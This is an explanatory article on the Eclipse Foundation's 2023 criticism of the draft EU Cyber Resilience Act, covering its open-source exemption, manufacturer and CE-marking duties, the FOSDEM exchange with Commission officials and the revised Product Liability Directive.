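# The Eclipse Foundation's campaign against the draft EU Cyber Resilience Act

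## The September 2022 draft and its exemption for open source

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a European Union regulation that sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 15 September 2022, and the EU adopted it in October 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. Before its adoption, the draft met opposition from people who write and publish open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels-based non-profit that hosts several hundred open-source projects, was one of the critics. Its executive director, Mike Milinkovich, argued in early 2023 that the draft would legally make the Foundation a manufacturer, with duties it could not meet.

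The Commission proposes EU laws but cannot enact them. According to *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), the European Parliament's summary of the file, Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, which is made up of member states' ministers. Each settles its own position, and the two then agree on a final text in closed negotiations called trilogues, with the Commission's help. Critics had about ten months after the draft appeared to influence those positions, since European Sources Online dates both Parliament's committee position and the Council's to 19 July 2023.

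### Open-source licences and the Eclipse Foundation

Copyright law generally forbids copying a program without the owner's permission. An open-source licence gives that permission in advance, to everyone and for any purpose, on a few conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. The author often never learns who the users are. Nearly all of these licences also carry a disclaimer: the author supplies the software "as is", with no promise that it works or is safe, and accepts no liability for damage as far as the law allows. That last qualification matters, because a disclaimer limits what a user can claim from the author and has no effect on a duty that a public authority enforces. (A companion proposal on product liability, also from September 2022, bore on the claims themselves.)

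The Eclipse Foundation began in 2004 as an American non-profit, built around a programming tool that IBM had released as open source. Since January 2021 it has been based in Brussels as a non-profit association under Belgian law. Its members are largely businesses, which pay annual dues. Developers, many of them employed by those businesses, write the code, while the Foundation runs the shared infrastructure, checks the legal origin of contributions and publishes the software free of charge. The Foundation is a non-profit, but companies finance it and build its software into their own products, so any rule that depends on the word "commercial" is hard to apply to it.

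### What the Commission proposed, and why

The European Commission gave its reasons in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), document COM(2022) 454. It said that too many products had vulnerabilities and received security updates irregularly or not at all, and that buyers had too little information to choose the safer ones. It put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at EUR 5.5 trillion by 2021. Its examples included the WannaCry worm, which hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, and an attack through Kaseya's network administration software, which forced a Swedish supermarket chain to close all 500 of its shops.

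Existing EU law covered the security of some devices and the software inside them, but not software that people obtain separately, such as a browser or a database. The Commission considered a narrower law that would have excluded such software, but chose one that covered all software and required outside checks for the critical kinds. Respondents to its public consultation, which drew 176 replies, rated the broader option 4.08 out of 5 for effectiveness, while producers rated it slightly lower, at 3.85. The choice mattered a great deal for open source, because much of it is distributed separately.

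The Commission estimated that compliance would cost businesses up to EUR 29 billion, in a market with a turnover of EUR 1,485 billion, and that companies would save EUR 180 to 290 billion a year through fewer and cheaper security incidents. It gave no period for the EUR 29 billion, but even if the whole cost recurred every year, the estimated savings would be six to ten times as large. These totals show little about who would bear the cost. The Commission expected that users might face higher prices, which is how a manufacturer would normally recover its compliance costs, but a publisher that gives its software away cannot recover them this way.

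The draft covered "products with digital elements", meaning any hardware or software product, including components supplied separately, whose foreseeable use involves a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. That definition covers nearly all useful programs. The Commission exempted medical devices, motor vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, and products made only for military or national security purposes. It also left most online services to a separate law. Manufacturers would have had to start reporting security problems 12 months after the law entered into force and meet the other requirements after 24 months. Fines for breaking the main obligations could reach EUR 15 million or, for a business, 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover if that was higher.

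### How a product earns the CE mark

For its machinery the Commission used the EU's general framework for product law, which already applies to goods as different as toys, lifts and radio equipment. The visible part is the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets the EU rules that apply to it. The manufacturer affixes the mark itself; no authority awards it. Behind the mark lies a sequence of steps, which the Commission set out partly in the articles and partly in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2022). For a piece of software it would have run like this:

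1. The manufacturer assesses the product's cybersecurity risks and uses the result at every stage from planning to maintenance.
2. It builds the product to meet a list of essential requirements. One of these applies to every product without exception: it must ship without any known exploitable vulnerability. Others, such as secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and encryption of relevant data, apply where the risk assessment makes them relevant.
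3. It compiles a technical file with a description of the design, the risk assessment, test reports and an account of how it handles vulnerabilities. The file includes a software bill of materials, which is a formal list of the components inside the program. The manufacturer keeps the file for ten years.
4. It carries out a conformity assessment, the check that the product and the manufacturer's own processes meet the requirements, or has an outside body do so.
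5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and thereby takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance.
6. It places the CE mark on the declaration or on the product's website, since software has no casing to stamp.
7. After release it fixes vulnerabilities and distributes security updates free of charge, for the product's expected lifetime or five years, whichever is shorter. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

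A security fix that left a program's purpose and risks unchanged normally counted as maintenance. The European Commission treated an update as a substantial modification if it raised the level of risk or changed the original functions in a way that the risk assessment did not foresee. The manufacturer would then have to verify compliance again and, where applicable, repeat the conformity assessment. Developers could release unfinished software that did not comply, provided that it was available only for a limited testing period and carried a visible notice of its status. This rule suits a firm that runs a short public trial before a launch better than a project that keeps its code permanently public while working on it.

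For step four, manufacturers could assess most products themselves. The European Commission listed the exceptions as "critical" products in two classes. Class I included browsers, password managers, virtual private network software and network management systems. Their manufacturers could still assess them, but only if they fully applied harmonised standards (technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), common specifications from the Commission, or a recognised certification scheme. Where none of these existed, an outside assessment became compulsory, so the burden on class I depended heavily on whether the standards would arrive in time. An outside body always had to take part in assessing class II products, which included operating systems for servers, desktops and phones, and the software that runs virtual machines and containers.

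Such a body could examine the product's design and samples of its critical parts, or approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system. Either way it would charge fees, which the Commission wanted lower for small and medium-sized firms. The draft classified products by their core function, so a device was not critical merely because it contained a critical component. The classification did not depend on whether a product was free or who had written it. Several of the listed categories, including operating systems and browsers, have prominent open-source examples.

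### Who would be a manufacturer

All these duties fall on the manufacturer, so much depends on how the draft defines that word. Article 3 defines a manufacturer as any natural or legal person who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. An individual could therefore qualify, and so could an organisation that employs no programmers. The European Commission did not define "markets", a word that does not clearly describe putting code on a public web page for anyone to download.

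Companies that build open-source components into their own products would count as the manufacturers of those products whether or not the components' publishers were exempt. The draft required manufacturers to exercise due diligence to make sure that third-party components did not compromise security, and to report any vulnerability they found to whoever maintained the component. Open-source code inside a commercial product would therefore have received some scrutiny even if its publisher had no duties. This supports a generous exemption, since the law would still have applied where a business profits from the code. But the argument does not cover the open-source programs that many people and organisations install directly, with no manufacturer in between.

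### Recital 10, clause by clause

The exemption for open source was in recital 10. Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law; they guide interpretation but are not rules. Article 2, which lists what the regulation does not cover, did not mention open source. The articles supported the exemption indirectly, because the draft applied only to products made available "in the course of a commercial activity". But this is the ordinary test for every regulated product, and Article 3 did not define commercial activity. On this reading, the draft gave open-source software no special treatment and only explained how the ordinary test might apply to it.

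The European Commission wrote in the recital that, to avoid hampering innovation or research, the regulation should not cover open-source programs "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". The phrase "developed or supplied" is ambiguous. If a company's salaried engineers write a program as part of their job and a non-profit publishes it at no charge, the development is commercial but the supply perhaps is not. The phrase could mean that non-commercial supply is enough for the exemption, or that development and supply must both be non-commercial.

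The next sentence is the most generous part, applying the exemption "in particular" to software, including its source code and modified versions, that is openly shared and that anyone can freely access, use, modify and redistribute. Open-source licences grant those freedoms, so a reader who stopped there could conclude that the Commission had exempted practically all open-source software.

The final sentence takes much of this back. A commercial activity in software, the Commission wrote, "might be characterized" by more than a price for the product. It gave three further signs:

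- a price for technical support services;
- a software platform through which the manufacturer makes money from other services;
- the use of personal data for any purpose beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

The support clause probably covers the most open source software, because developers often fund free programs by selling help and maintenance. The platform clause would cover, for example, a free mobile operating system whose maker earns its money from an app store. The data clause would clearly cover a program that collects personal information for advertising, and probably one that collects it to learn which features people like, since that purpose is not among the permitted ones.

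The word "might" means that these are only indications, with no threshold and no claim to be complete. A project that sold one support contract a year could not tell from the text whether it was exempt. It is also unclear whose income counts, because only the platform clause names the manufacturer as the party that earns the money. If a firm sells support for a program that an unrelated non-profit publishes, the wording does not settle whether this makes the non-profit's own supply commercial.

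### The Blue Guide test

Lawyers turn to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for help with such questions. Its 2022 edition appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) on 29 June, less than three months before the draft. The handbook is not binding, but ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a notice from a British accountancy body, calls it key to interpreting the rules.

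The Blue Guide defines commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context", and non-profit organisations that operate in such a context may be covered. Authorities are to decide case by case, using factors such as the regularity of the supplies, the characteristics of the product and the intentions of the supplier. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial. However, giving a product away counts as transferring it, just as selling or leasing it does.

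This test is easy to apply at the extremes. A student who posts a small program online once is a hobbyist, and a software company that gives away a basic edition to attract paying customers is in business. A non-profit that regularly publishes industrial-grade software is harder to classify. Regularity, the first factor in the handbook's list, suggests that its activity is commercial, and being a non-profit would not by itself exempt it. The Foundation applied this test to itself in January 2023.

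### The first objections

By then others had already objected in public. In October 2022 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, published *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem*, which examines how much the exemption promised in recital 10 would help non-profits that publish open-source software. It also raises the problem of outside assessment, because many of the uses of open source that had helped people to start companies and to learn arguably involved critical products, in some cases class II.

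NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit that writes open-source software for the internet's domain name and routing systems, published its own objection in November 2022. It gives its programs away and funds part of the work by selling support contracts. Charging for support is the first of the Commission's three additional signs of commercial activity.

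## January and February 2023: whether the Foundation was a manufacturer and what it would have to do

Milinkovich published the Eclipse Foundation's reading of the draft on 15 January 2023 in a long blog post, *European Cyber Resilience Act*. He worked out what would happen if lawmakers adopted the text unchanged. He left aside possible amendments and questions of liability, listed his assumptions, and asked readers to tell him where he had misunderstood the law. He noted that the Foundation was better prepared than most open-source organisations because it had staff, a security team, written security procedures and build servers that most of its projects shared, but he still feared that the duties would "cripple" it.

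### The assumptions

Milinkovich assumed that any project software the public could download, install and run was a product with digital elements. Developers make these ready-to-run programs, called binaries, by compiling source code. The draft supports his assumption, because the Commission treated compiling, building and packaging software and offering it for download as forms of production in recital 46 of the copy circulated by the Council of the European Union.

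Milinkovich also assumed that the Foundation was the manufacturer of these binaries. He relied on the marketing half of the draft's definition, because the Foundation owns every project's trademark and, when it can afford to, promotes the binaries as its own works. Whether the Foundation met the development half is less certain. Employees of member companies write much of the code, so a lawyer could argue that the Foundation neither develops it nor has it developed. Recital 46 weakens that argument, since the Foundation's shared servers build many of the binaries. Giving up the trademarks would have been a poor way to avoid being a manufacturer, because common ownership of the names stops any one company from controlling a project.

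The last assumption was that the Foundation supplied its software in the course of a commercial activity. Milinkovich gave five grounds for it:

- The Foundation is an association of hundreds of businesses and not a charity.
- Full-time employees of member companies, or consultants who earn their living from project work, commonly write the software.
- Businesses can adopt it immediately, either in their products or in their daily work.
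- Releases are regular. The Eclipse IDE, a program for writing software, had not missed a release date in over 15 years.
- The quality matches that of commercial products.

These grounds follow the factors in the Blue Guide. Business users and regular releases fit it closely, but quality is a weak ground because it would allow a non-profit to escape regulation by publishing worse software. Recital 10 lists none of the five as signs of commercial activity. The Foundation doesn't charge for the software, and consultants who sell services around it keep the income. Officials could therefore have exempted the Foundation if they started from the recital, but would probably have covered it if they started from the Blue Guide.

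### One release, step by step

On these assumptions, more than 400 projects would have had to meet a manufacturer's duties. For a new release of Oniro, a project that develops an operating system for connected devices, the Foundation would have had to decide which category of product it was. Milinkovich listed Oniro as "highly critical", but the draft left the Commission to name highly critical categories later, and the Commission had not yet named any. Oniro was more likely to fall into class II, which included several kinds of operating system, and would then have needed an outside assessment. Milinkovich did not know what the assessment would cost but assumed that it would be substantial, partly because most Eclipse projects, unlike most other fields with CE marking, have no established standards to test against.

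Before the release, the Oniro developers would have to assess its security risks, justify their development methods in light of those risks, and write technical documentation, including a description of the architecture. They would also have to list the program's components, at least those it uses directly. The Eclipse Foundation hoped to produce such lists for all its projects but considered this a very significant effort. The Foundation would also have to monitor the listed components for newly discovered vulnerabilities, which Milinkovich described as a problem nobody in open source had solved.

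Someone would then have to attest that the release contained no known exploitable vulnerability. An operating system contains components from many other projects, so even a minor flaw that a stranger reported the day before could delay the release. NLnet Labs, CZ.NIC, ISC and NetDEF, four non-profits that maintain software for running the internet, developed this objection in a joint submission, *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2023). The draft did not define "known exploitable vulnerability" and made no allowance for severity, so developers would have to spend time on trivial flaws instead of preventing serious ones.

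Next, an officer of the Foundation would sign the declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and keep the files for ten years. Milinkovich estimated that the projects made several hundred releases a year and expected the Foundation to have to repeat the procedure for each one. At 300 releases a year, for example, the Foundation would hold 3,000 sets of documents after ten years.

This estimate is probably too high, because releases that only fixed faults would normally have counted as maintenance rather than substantial modifications. Milinkovich did not say how many releases only fixed faults. NLnet Labs, CZ.NIC, ISC and NetDEF could not tell which of their own releases would count as substantial modifications.

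After the release, the Foundation would have to tell users about security updates. Most Eclipse programs require no registration and send no data back, so the Foundation does not know who uses them. Milinkovich concluded that every project would need new infrastructure for notifying users. But the draft required such notices only "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment. Recital 35 allowed manufacturers to meet a related duty, informing users of security incidents, through a website. If authorities had accepted a website notice for updates too, the Foundation could have notified users at little expense.

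Even with these corrections, each of the 400 projects would have needed a risk assessment, technical documentation and a component list, and the Foundation would have been legally responsible for all of them. The Foundation can set rules for its projects, but it cannot order most of the people who would have to follow them to do this work, as a company could, because it does not employ them. It also has no sales revenue to pay others to do it.

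### Test builds that stay online

Between releases, many Eclipse projects publish unfinished nightly, weekly and milestone builds and leave them online indefinitely. Article 4(3) of the draft allowed unfinished software only for a limited time and required a notice that it was available only for testing.

Permanent builds exceed that time limit, and projects have good reason to keep them. When a fault appears, testers can run older builds to find the version in which it began, which helps identify the change that caused it. ISC, one of the four internet non-profits, keeps 20 years of its releases in a public archive.

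The restriction to testing was harder to satisfy. An open-source licence permits use for any purpose, so a notice limiting a build to testing would contradict its licence. The Foundation could not put its test builds under a narrower licence without the consent of every contributor, because it does not own the copyright. Under Recital 21, developers should also carry out a risk assessment before releasing a test version and meet the security requirements as far as possible, a duty Milinkovich did not mention. This would be a heavy demand on a project that publishes a build every night, unless one assessment could cover many builds.

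NLnet Labs, CZ.NIC, ISC and NetDEF asked lawmakers to remove the time limit for open-source software. That would have saved the archives but left the conflict with the licences unresolved. Most of the critics concentrated on the exemption for non-commercial supply, because a publisher that qualified for it would have had none of these problems.

### Paid support at NLnet Labs

The exemption was a problem for NLnet Labs because the organization earned income from support contracts. Maarten Aertsen, who worked there, explained in *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* why it depends on this income. Two of its programs had an estimated 2,000 installations and 1,400 user networks respectively, but fewer than ten users helped fund their development.

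Aertsen expected almost all of NLnet Labs' software to count as critical. The four internet non-profits doubted that suitable European standards would exist to allow self-assessment in class I, because their engineers write technical standards in open international forums and have little presence in the European standards bodies. Aertsen objected to the money and time that proving compliance would take from programming, but not to most of the security requirements themselves, some of which had originated in open-source projects.

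The four non-profits also warned that volunteers who maintain an important program would keep their exemption if they stayed unpaid but could lose it if they sold support, even if the income let them work on security full-time. They described the recital as stricter than the Blue Guide, which calls for case-by-case judgement, because the recital seemed to treat any related charge as decisive. This overstates the text, in which a charge for support only "might" indicate commercial activity, though a small charity would still have little reason to risk a fine by relying on that word.

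The submission also questioned the Commission's evidence. The main body of the impact assessment mentioned open source once. An annex appeared to rely on a single paper, by a researcher at a closed-source software company, for the claim that commercial and non-commercial open source can be separated.

Deleting the words about technical support would have helped NLnet Labs a good deal but done little for the Foundation, whose difficulty came from its business members, business users and regular releases.

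### Proposals for a different exemption

The Foundation also backed a broader set of changes, which OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank for open technology, submitted to the Commission on 23 January 2023 with the support of four other organisations. OpenForum Europe's *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023) made three objections to recital 10. First, the recital gave its purpose as protecting innovation and research, which could lead a court to exempt only software connected with research. Second, it was a recital that used "should", but publishers needed an article that used "shall". Third, it depended on the word "commercial", although a single program may involve volunteers, contractors, support firms and people rewarded for reporting flaws.

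The submission then offered four alternatives for the regulation as a whole:

- Make compliance voluntary, as a seal of quality, and perhaps require public administrations to use only software that carries it.
- Keep the rules mandatory in general but exempt open-source software, with certification available to projects that want it.
- Move the duties away from manufacturers and distributors, so that a third party could take a program, review and document it, and obtain certification.
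- Begin with specific product categories and extend the law later, leaving out components and standalone software.

The voluntary seal would have abandoned the Commission's main aim, and the narrower scope resembled an option the Commission had already rejected. Moving the duties suited the Foundation best, because a company that wanted a certified version of an Eclipse program could have paid for certification itself. OpenForum Europe left open who should carry the duties if no such company came forward.

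The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, gave a more specific answer. Its *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it’s dangerous* recommended excluding everything that happens before a program's commercial deployment and placing responsibility for the CE mark only on those who benefit commercially from the deployment. The Foundation would then have had no manufacturer's duties for its free downloads, but a company that sold a device containing Eclipse software would have. The proposal is weak on software that people install directly from the Foundation. Because there is no seller in between, either nobody would be responsible for the CE mark or the businesses using the program would have to certify it themselves.

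Others wanted to keep the structure of the draft and change the test. GitHub's *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023), from the company that runs the largest site for sharing code, proposed to cover open-source software only when someone offers it as a "paid or monetised product". Technical support, consulting and sponsorship would not count, and the exemption would move into Article 2. GitHub cited NLnet Labs as an example of a publisher that this should protect. The Foundation would probably have benefited too, since its members' dues resemble sponsorship more than a price. Its position would still have depended on whether "monetised" referred to the publisher's income or to that of the companies around it. (The December 2023 compromise used the same verb and tied it to the manufacturer, according to OpenForum Europe's *EU Cyber Resilience Act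 Takes a Leap Forward* (2023).)

*The Cyber Resilience Act*, a paper by the European digital rights network EDRi, proposed exempting non-profits and the smallest businesses that publish or deploy open-source software. In October 2022, the Internet Society had asked for an exemption for open-source software distributed on a not-for-profit basis. A publisher can check its legal form far more easily than whether its activity is commercial, and EDRi's rule would have exempted both NLnet Labs and the Foundation. Its drawback is that large companies could have avoided the duties at the point of publication by developing software together through a non-profit, though they would still have been responsible for the products they built with it.

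### The Commission's replies at FOSDEM

On 4 February 2023 the critics met the officials in public at FOSDEM, a yearly conference of open-source developers in Brussels. According to the programme for the session *How regulating software for the European market could impact FOSS*, Benjamin Bögel presented the CRA for the Commission, Omar Ennaji presented the Commission's proposal on product liability, and Aertsen also spoke.

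Bögel explained that the Commission had exempted non-commercial open source because regulating people who make no profit from a product would be unfair and might discourage them from continuing. The Foundation gives its binaries away on a non-profit basis, so it had a good claim to exemption by that reasoning, but the draft did not use profit as the test.

Audience members asked why the Commission could not use a word other than "commercial". Bögel replied that the concept runs through EU product law and that the manufacturers he had consulted wanted a framework they already knew. This is a fair reason to keep the term, but it doesn't help a foundation work out whether the term applies to it. The concept was also less uniform than his reply suggested. Aertsen pointed out that the CRA and the liability proposal gave different examples of commercial activity. Ennaji answered that almost 40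 years of court decisions had produced a set of indications but no exact boundary.

Bögel objected that if all open source were exempt, makers of proprietary software would publish their code to escape the law. Some of the critics had asked for this exemption, which was one of OpenForum Europe's four alternatives and one of the solutions that the internet non-profits proposed. Part of the audience welcomed the prospect of more open code. Fewer firms might have switched than Bögel feared, because competitors may copy code once it is open. Still, the risk was real enough that a later Open Source Initiative post, *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, also warned of a significant loophole. The objection is much weaker against GitHub's proposal, under which a company that sold its open-source program would remain covered.

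Bögel responded to fears about the workload by saying that the requirements varied with risk and that manufacturers could assess most products themselves, with only about 10% on the critical list. This answered part of Milinkovich's concern. He had named seven of the Foundation's more than 400 projects as examples of critical or highly critical products, so the Foundation might rarely have needed outside assessments. It would still have had to produce the policies, risk assessments, component lists and signed declarations, which made up most of the work he had listed.

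The answer helped NLnet Labs less, because most of its products were probably critical. Aertsen asked the officials to allow self-assessment for every critical product that is fully open source. A year later, Aertsen reported in *What I learned in Brussels* (2024) that the final law allows this if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.

A questioner also asked whether the law would cover charities such as NLnet Labs. Bögel said he could give no general answer because open-source projects are funded in so many ways that each case needs its own assessment. He suggested that lawmakers could add important examples to the text, and he promised guidance on other cases once the law was in force. Manufacturers would then have had 24 months to meet most of the requirements, so the guidance might have come in time. Until it came, a non-profit would have had to decide whether to hire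 compliance staff without knowing whether the law applied to it.

The officials differed in emphasis on paid support. Ennaji counted services sold to a company that uses the software as commercial activity, as NLnet Labs had feared. Bögel suggested that recovering costs might be different from making money. His distinction would have favoured NLnet Labs, and perhaps the Foundation, but neither could rely on it because recital 10 made no such distinction for support fees.

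## February and March 2023: the liability argument and its correction

In his January post, Milinkovich had warned only briefly that the CRA could upset the arrangement in which people publish free software without accepting liability for it. He took up this warning on 23 February 2023 in *Good Intentions and Unintended Consequences*, where he looked beyond the Foundation to the companies and projects around it. He agreed that it was time to regulate software and thought the rules probably had to include open source in some way, but he objected to making the publishers of free software liable for it.

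### Who should pay for the security of free software

Much of the code in a modern product does nothing to distinguish it from competing products. Almost every program has to connect to a network, store data and check passwords, so companies share the cost of such code by developing it as open source. Milinkovich cited an estimate that open source makes up 80 to 90 percent of most modern software.

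Publishers give the software away, so its price doesn't indicate its value. Milinkovich argued that a component gains value through use and can become critical to security in the same way. His example was Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to log events. So many companies had built this seemingly low-risk tool into their systems that a flaw discovered in 2021, known as Log4Shell, endangered computers around the world.

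The publishers receive none of the income from this use. Milinkovich concluded that only the users of open source have the money to secure it, and that the law should therefore place the duties on the businesses that commercialise it.

His point about use is strong. How much a flaw in Log4j matters depends on whether the program around it runs a game or a hospital, and usually only the company that builds that program knows which. The point about money is overstated, because many of the Foundation's own members are users who pay dues and supply programmers. If every duty fell on users, a thousand companies might each examine the same component, when one repair by its publisher would protect all of them. Milinkovich did not explain what would lead the companies to share that work.

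### Four predictions and the Commission's reply

In the same post Milinkovich corrected a mistake from January, when he had written that the CRA would cover products "sold" in Europe. The draft covered products "made available" there, whether or not anyone paid for them. People can download most open-source software from anywhere, so a project in California with no European customers could still fall under the law. Milinkovich expected the duties to reach all software worldwide, which leaves out the draft's condition that the supply be commercial. But he was right that being outside Europe would not exempt a supplier, as Bögel had confirmed at FOSDEM.

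He then described what might happen if publishers had to accept liability, and called all of it hypothetical:

1. Projects outside Europe might declare that nobody may use their code there. European companies would then probably decide that they could no longer build products on platforms such as Linux and Kubernetes.
2. European projects could not avoid the law in this way. Small ones might close and take their code offline, while the Eclipse Foundation would have to buy a very large liability insurance policy.
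3. Package repositories, the sites from which developers download ready-made components, might cut off the EU. Milinkovich relied here on Brian Fox of Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, a major repository for Java.
4. European companies might contribute less to open-source projects for fear of becoming liable for their contributions.

Open-source licences allow everyone to use the software, so a project that wanted to ban use in Europe would have to change the licence for its future versions. European companies could keep using the earlier versions, but without security updates. Milinkovich also warned that the second outcome would threaten the EUR 65 to 95 billion that, according to a study for the Commission, open source adds to the EU's economy. That range covers the whole contribution of open source, so it is an upper limit on the damage and gives little indication of the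 likely loss.

At FOSDEM, 19 days before this post appeared, Bögel had rejected the idea of a withdrawal from Europe. An audience member asked him what would happen if developers outside the EU did not accept the CRA's obligations. He replied that the EU was, by some measures, the largest economy in the world, so everyone had a strong interest in supplying it. He added that very few companies had stopped serving the EU because of its data protection law, the GDPR.

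Milinkovich did not mention this reply, but his post contains an answer to it. Publishers of free software receive no revenue from their European users, so they lack the usual reason to accept regulation in return for market access. The companies that stayed in the European market under the GDPR generally had income there to protect. This argument is convincing for a volunteer project but less so for a large foundation, because its corporate members may sell products in Europe that contain its software and would have good reason to pay for compliance.

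### The correction of 10 March

In January and February, Milinkovich had blamed the CRA for undermining the licence disclaimers that protect publishers from liability. He withdrew this claim on 10 March in *Product Liability Directive* (2023), another post on his blog, Life at Eclipse. He explained that the CRA establishes who is responsible for the quality of software, particularly its security, and that the Product Liability Directive (PLD) would override the disclaimers. The PLD determines who must compensate people for harm from defective products. The Commission had proposed a revised PLD alongside the CRA.

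The PLD dates from 1985 and imposes no-fault liability. In an ordinary negligence case, someone whose boiler exploded would have to show that the manufacturer had been careless. Under the PLD, they have to prove that the boiler was defective and that the defect caused them damage, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable care may still have to pay. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Ennaji stressed at FOSDEM that this did not require software to be free of bugs.

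The revision explicitly made software, including AI systems, a product, and it added the loss or corruption of data to the damage people could claim for. A security vulnerability could count as a defect, and a manufacturer could be liable for failing to supply an update that fixed it. No contract term could limit this liability. As Milinkovich acknowledged, disclaimers had never been fully effective in Europe, so the revision would have extended an existing limit on them to many more cases. Three days later, Milinkovich (2023) told an Open Source Initiative mailing list in *Reconsidering the "unless required by applicable law" clauses on warranties* that exposure to claims in Europe would grow whatever the licences said, but that he could not say by how much.

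### Log4j and the Eclipse component

To work out who would pay, Milinkovich imagined a German company, BigCo GmbH, whose product loses a consumer's data because of a flaw in an open-source component.

In his first scenario the component is Log4j, which BigCo downloaded from Maven Central. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j, is the component's manufacturer, and Sonatype is its distributor. Both are American. Milinkovich read the draft as an ordered search for somebody in Europe who could be held responsible:

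- A manufacturer based in the EU is liable.
- If the manufacturer is elsewhere, liability falls on the importer or on the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.
- If there is no such party, each distributor is liable unless it can name one within a month.

BigCo manufactures the finished product and is also the importer of Log4j, because it brings the component into the EU. The consumer would therefore claim against BigCo, and Milinkovich thought the Apache Software Foundation would not be liable because it had no legal presence in Europe.

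In the second scenario the faulty component is the Eclipse Modeling Framework, from the Eclipse Foundation in Belgium. The component's manufacturer is now in the EU, so the search stops there. The draft made the manufacturers of the defective component and the finished product "jointly and severally" liable. The consumer could therefore claim the full sum from either BigCo or the Foundation, and whichever paid would have to recover a share from the other. Milinkovich concluded that the draft put European foundations at a disadvantage, which he assumed was unintended.

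The same order of liability removed Milinkovich's worry about repositories. A company like BigCo would stand between Maven Central and the consumer, and he could not think of a case in which the repository would have to pay. That undid the liability argument for his February prediction that repositories would cut off the EU. It also weakened the prediction that foreign projects would forbid use in Europe, since a project that faces no claims there has little reason to do so. He still feared for European projects.

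The Apache Software Foundation's position is less secure than he suggested. In the directive the EU later adopted, the importer's liability is "without prejudice" to that of the foreign manufacturer, so a consumer could in principle claim from both. The Apache Software Foundation's advantage would be mostly practical, because a consumer would find it easier to sue a company in Germany.

The second scenario also assumes that the Eclipse Foundation supplies its software commercially. Milinkovich thought that the PLD's exemption for open source had the same flaw as the CRA's, because both depended on the term "commercial activity". But the draft PLD listed only charging for the software and using personal data for unrelated purposes as signs of such activity, not support fees or income from a platform. The Foundation charges nothing for its software and most of its programs send no data back,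 so it had a better claim to exemption under the PLD than under the CRA. Ennaji had also told the FOSDEM audience that when a big company puts someone else's free software into its product, the commercial activity is the company's. On that view only BigCo would pay, although the draft did not state this clearly.

Taylor Wessing's *OSS and liability in light of the new Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the draft also excluded source code, which it treated as pure information and therefore not as a product. This exclusion would have been of little use because BigCo had downloaded a compiled file, the form in which many developers obtain Java components.

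Milinkovich asked lawmakers for a much clearer exclusion. He argued that an open-source component is closer to sulphuric acid, which buyers use for purposes the supplier never considered, and that people wrongly picture it as something like a braking system, which a supplier builds for a car. The Eclipse platform, for example, began as a base for programming tools and ended up in medical imaging devices and railway control systems. The comparison supports protecting a publisher when a buyer puts sound software to an unsuitable use, but it doesn't support a complete exemption, because the adopted directive also counts raw materials as products, and a company that sells contaminated acid can be liable for the harm.

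### The adopted directive

The EU adopted the revision on 23 October 2024 as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Lawmakers put the exemption into Article 2(2), which excludes open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". OpenForum Europe had asked for the CRA's exemption to be moved into an article in the same way. The directive still does not define commercial activity or resolve the ambiguity of "developed or supplied".

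The recitals are more helpful. The Council circulated the final text, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in September 2024. Under recital 14, contributing to non-commercial open-source software does not count as making it available on the market. Offering it on an open repository does not count either, unless done in the course of a commercial activity. Supply by non-profits is "in principle" not business-related, with the same exception. The exception is circular, but a court would now probably start by assuming that a non-profit is exempt.

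Recital 15 covers BigCo's situation almost exactly. When a manufacturer builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product, an injured person can hold that manufacturer liable, but not the software's manufacturer. BigCo would therefore pay in both scenarios. The Eclipse Foundation would owe nothing if the courts accepted that it supplied the software non-commercially, but its business members and regular releases leave some doubt about that.

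Even if a court decided against the Foundation, the European Union limited what an injured person could claim. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for those purposes. Many people who install Eclipse programs directly do so for work, so most claims would probably arise from consumer products that contain Eclipse components. Other laws cover data theft. Under Recital 20, someone who can restore lost data from a backup at no cost has not necessarily suffered a loss, so the consumer in Milinkovich's scenarios might have nothing to claim.

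BigCo could still try to recover its payment from the Foundation if both were liable. Article 15 invalidates disclaimers only "in relation to the injured person", so a licence disclaimer may continue to protect a publisher against another business, depending on national law. If a manufacturer has agreed by contract not to recover its costs from a small software company, Article 12(2) bars it from doing so. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their draft laws, and that the German government considered existing contract law sufficient.

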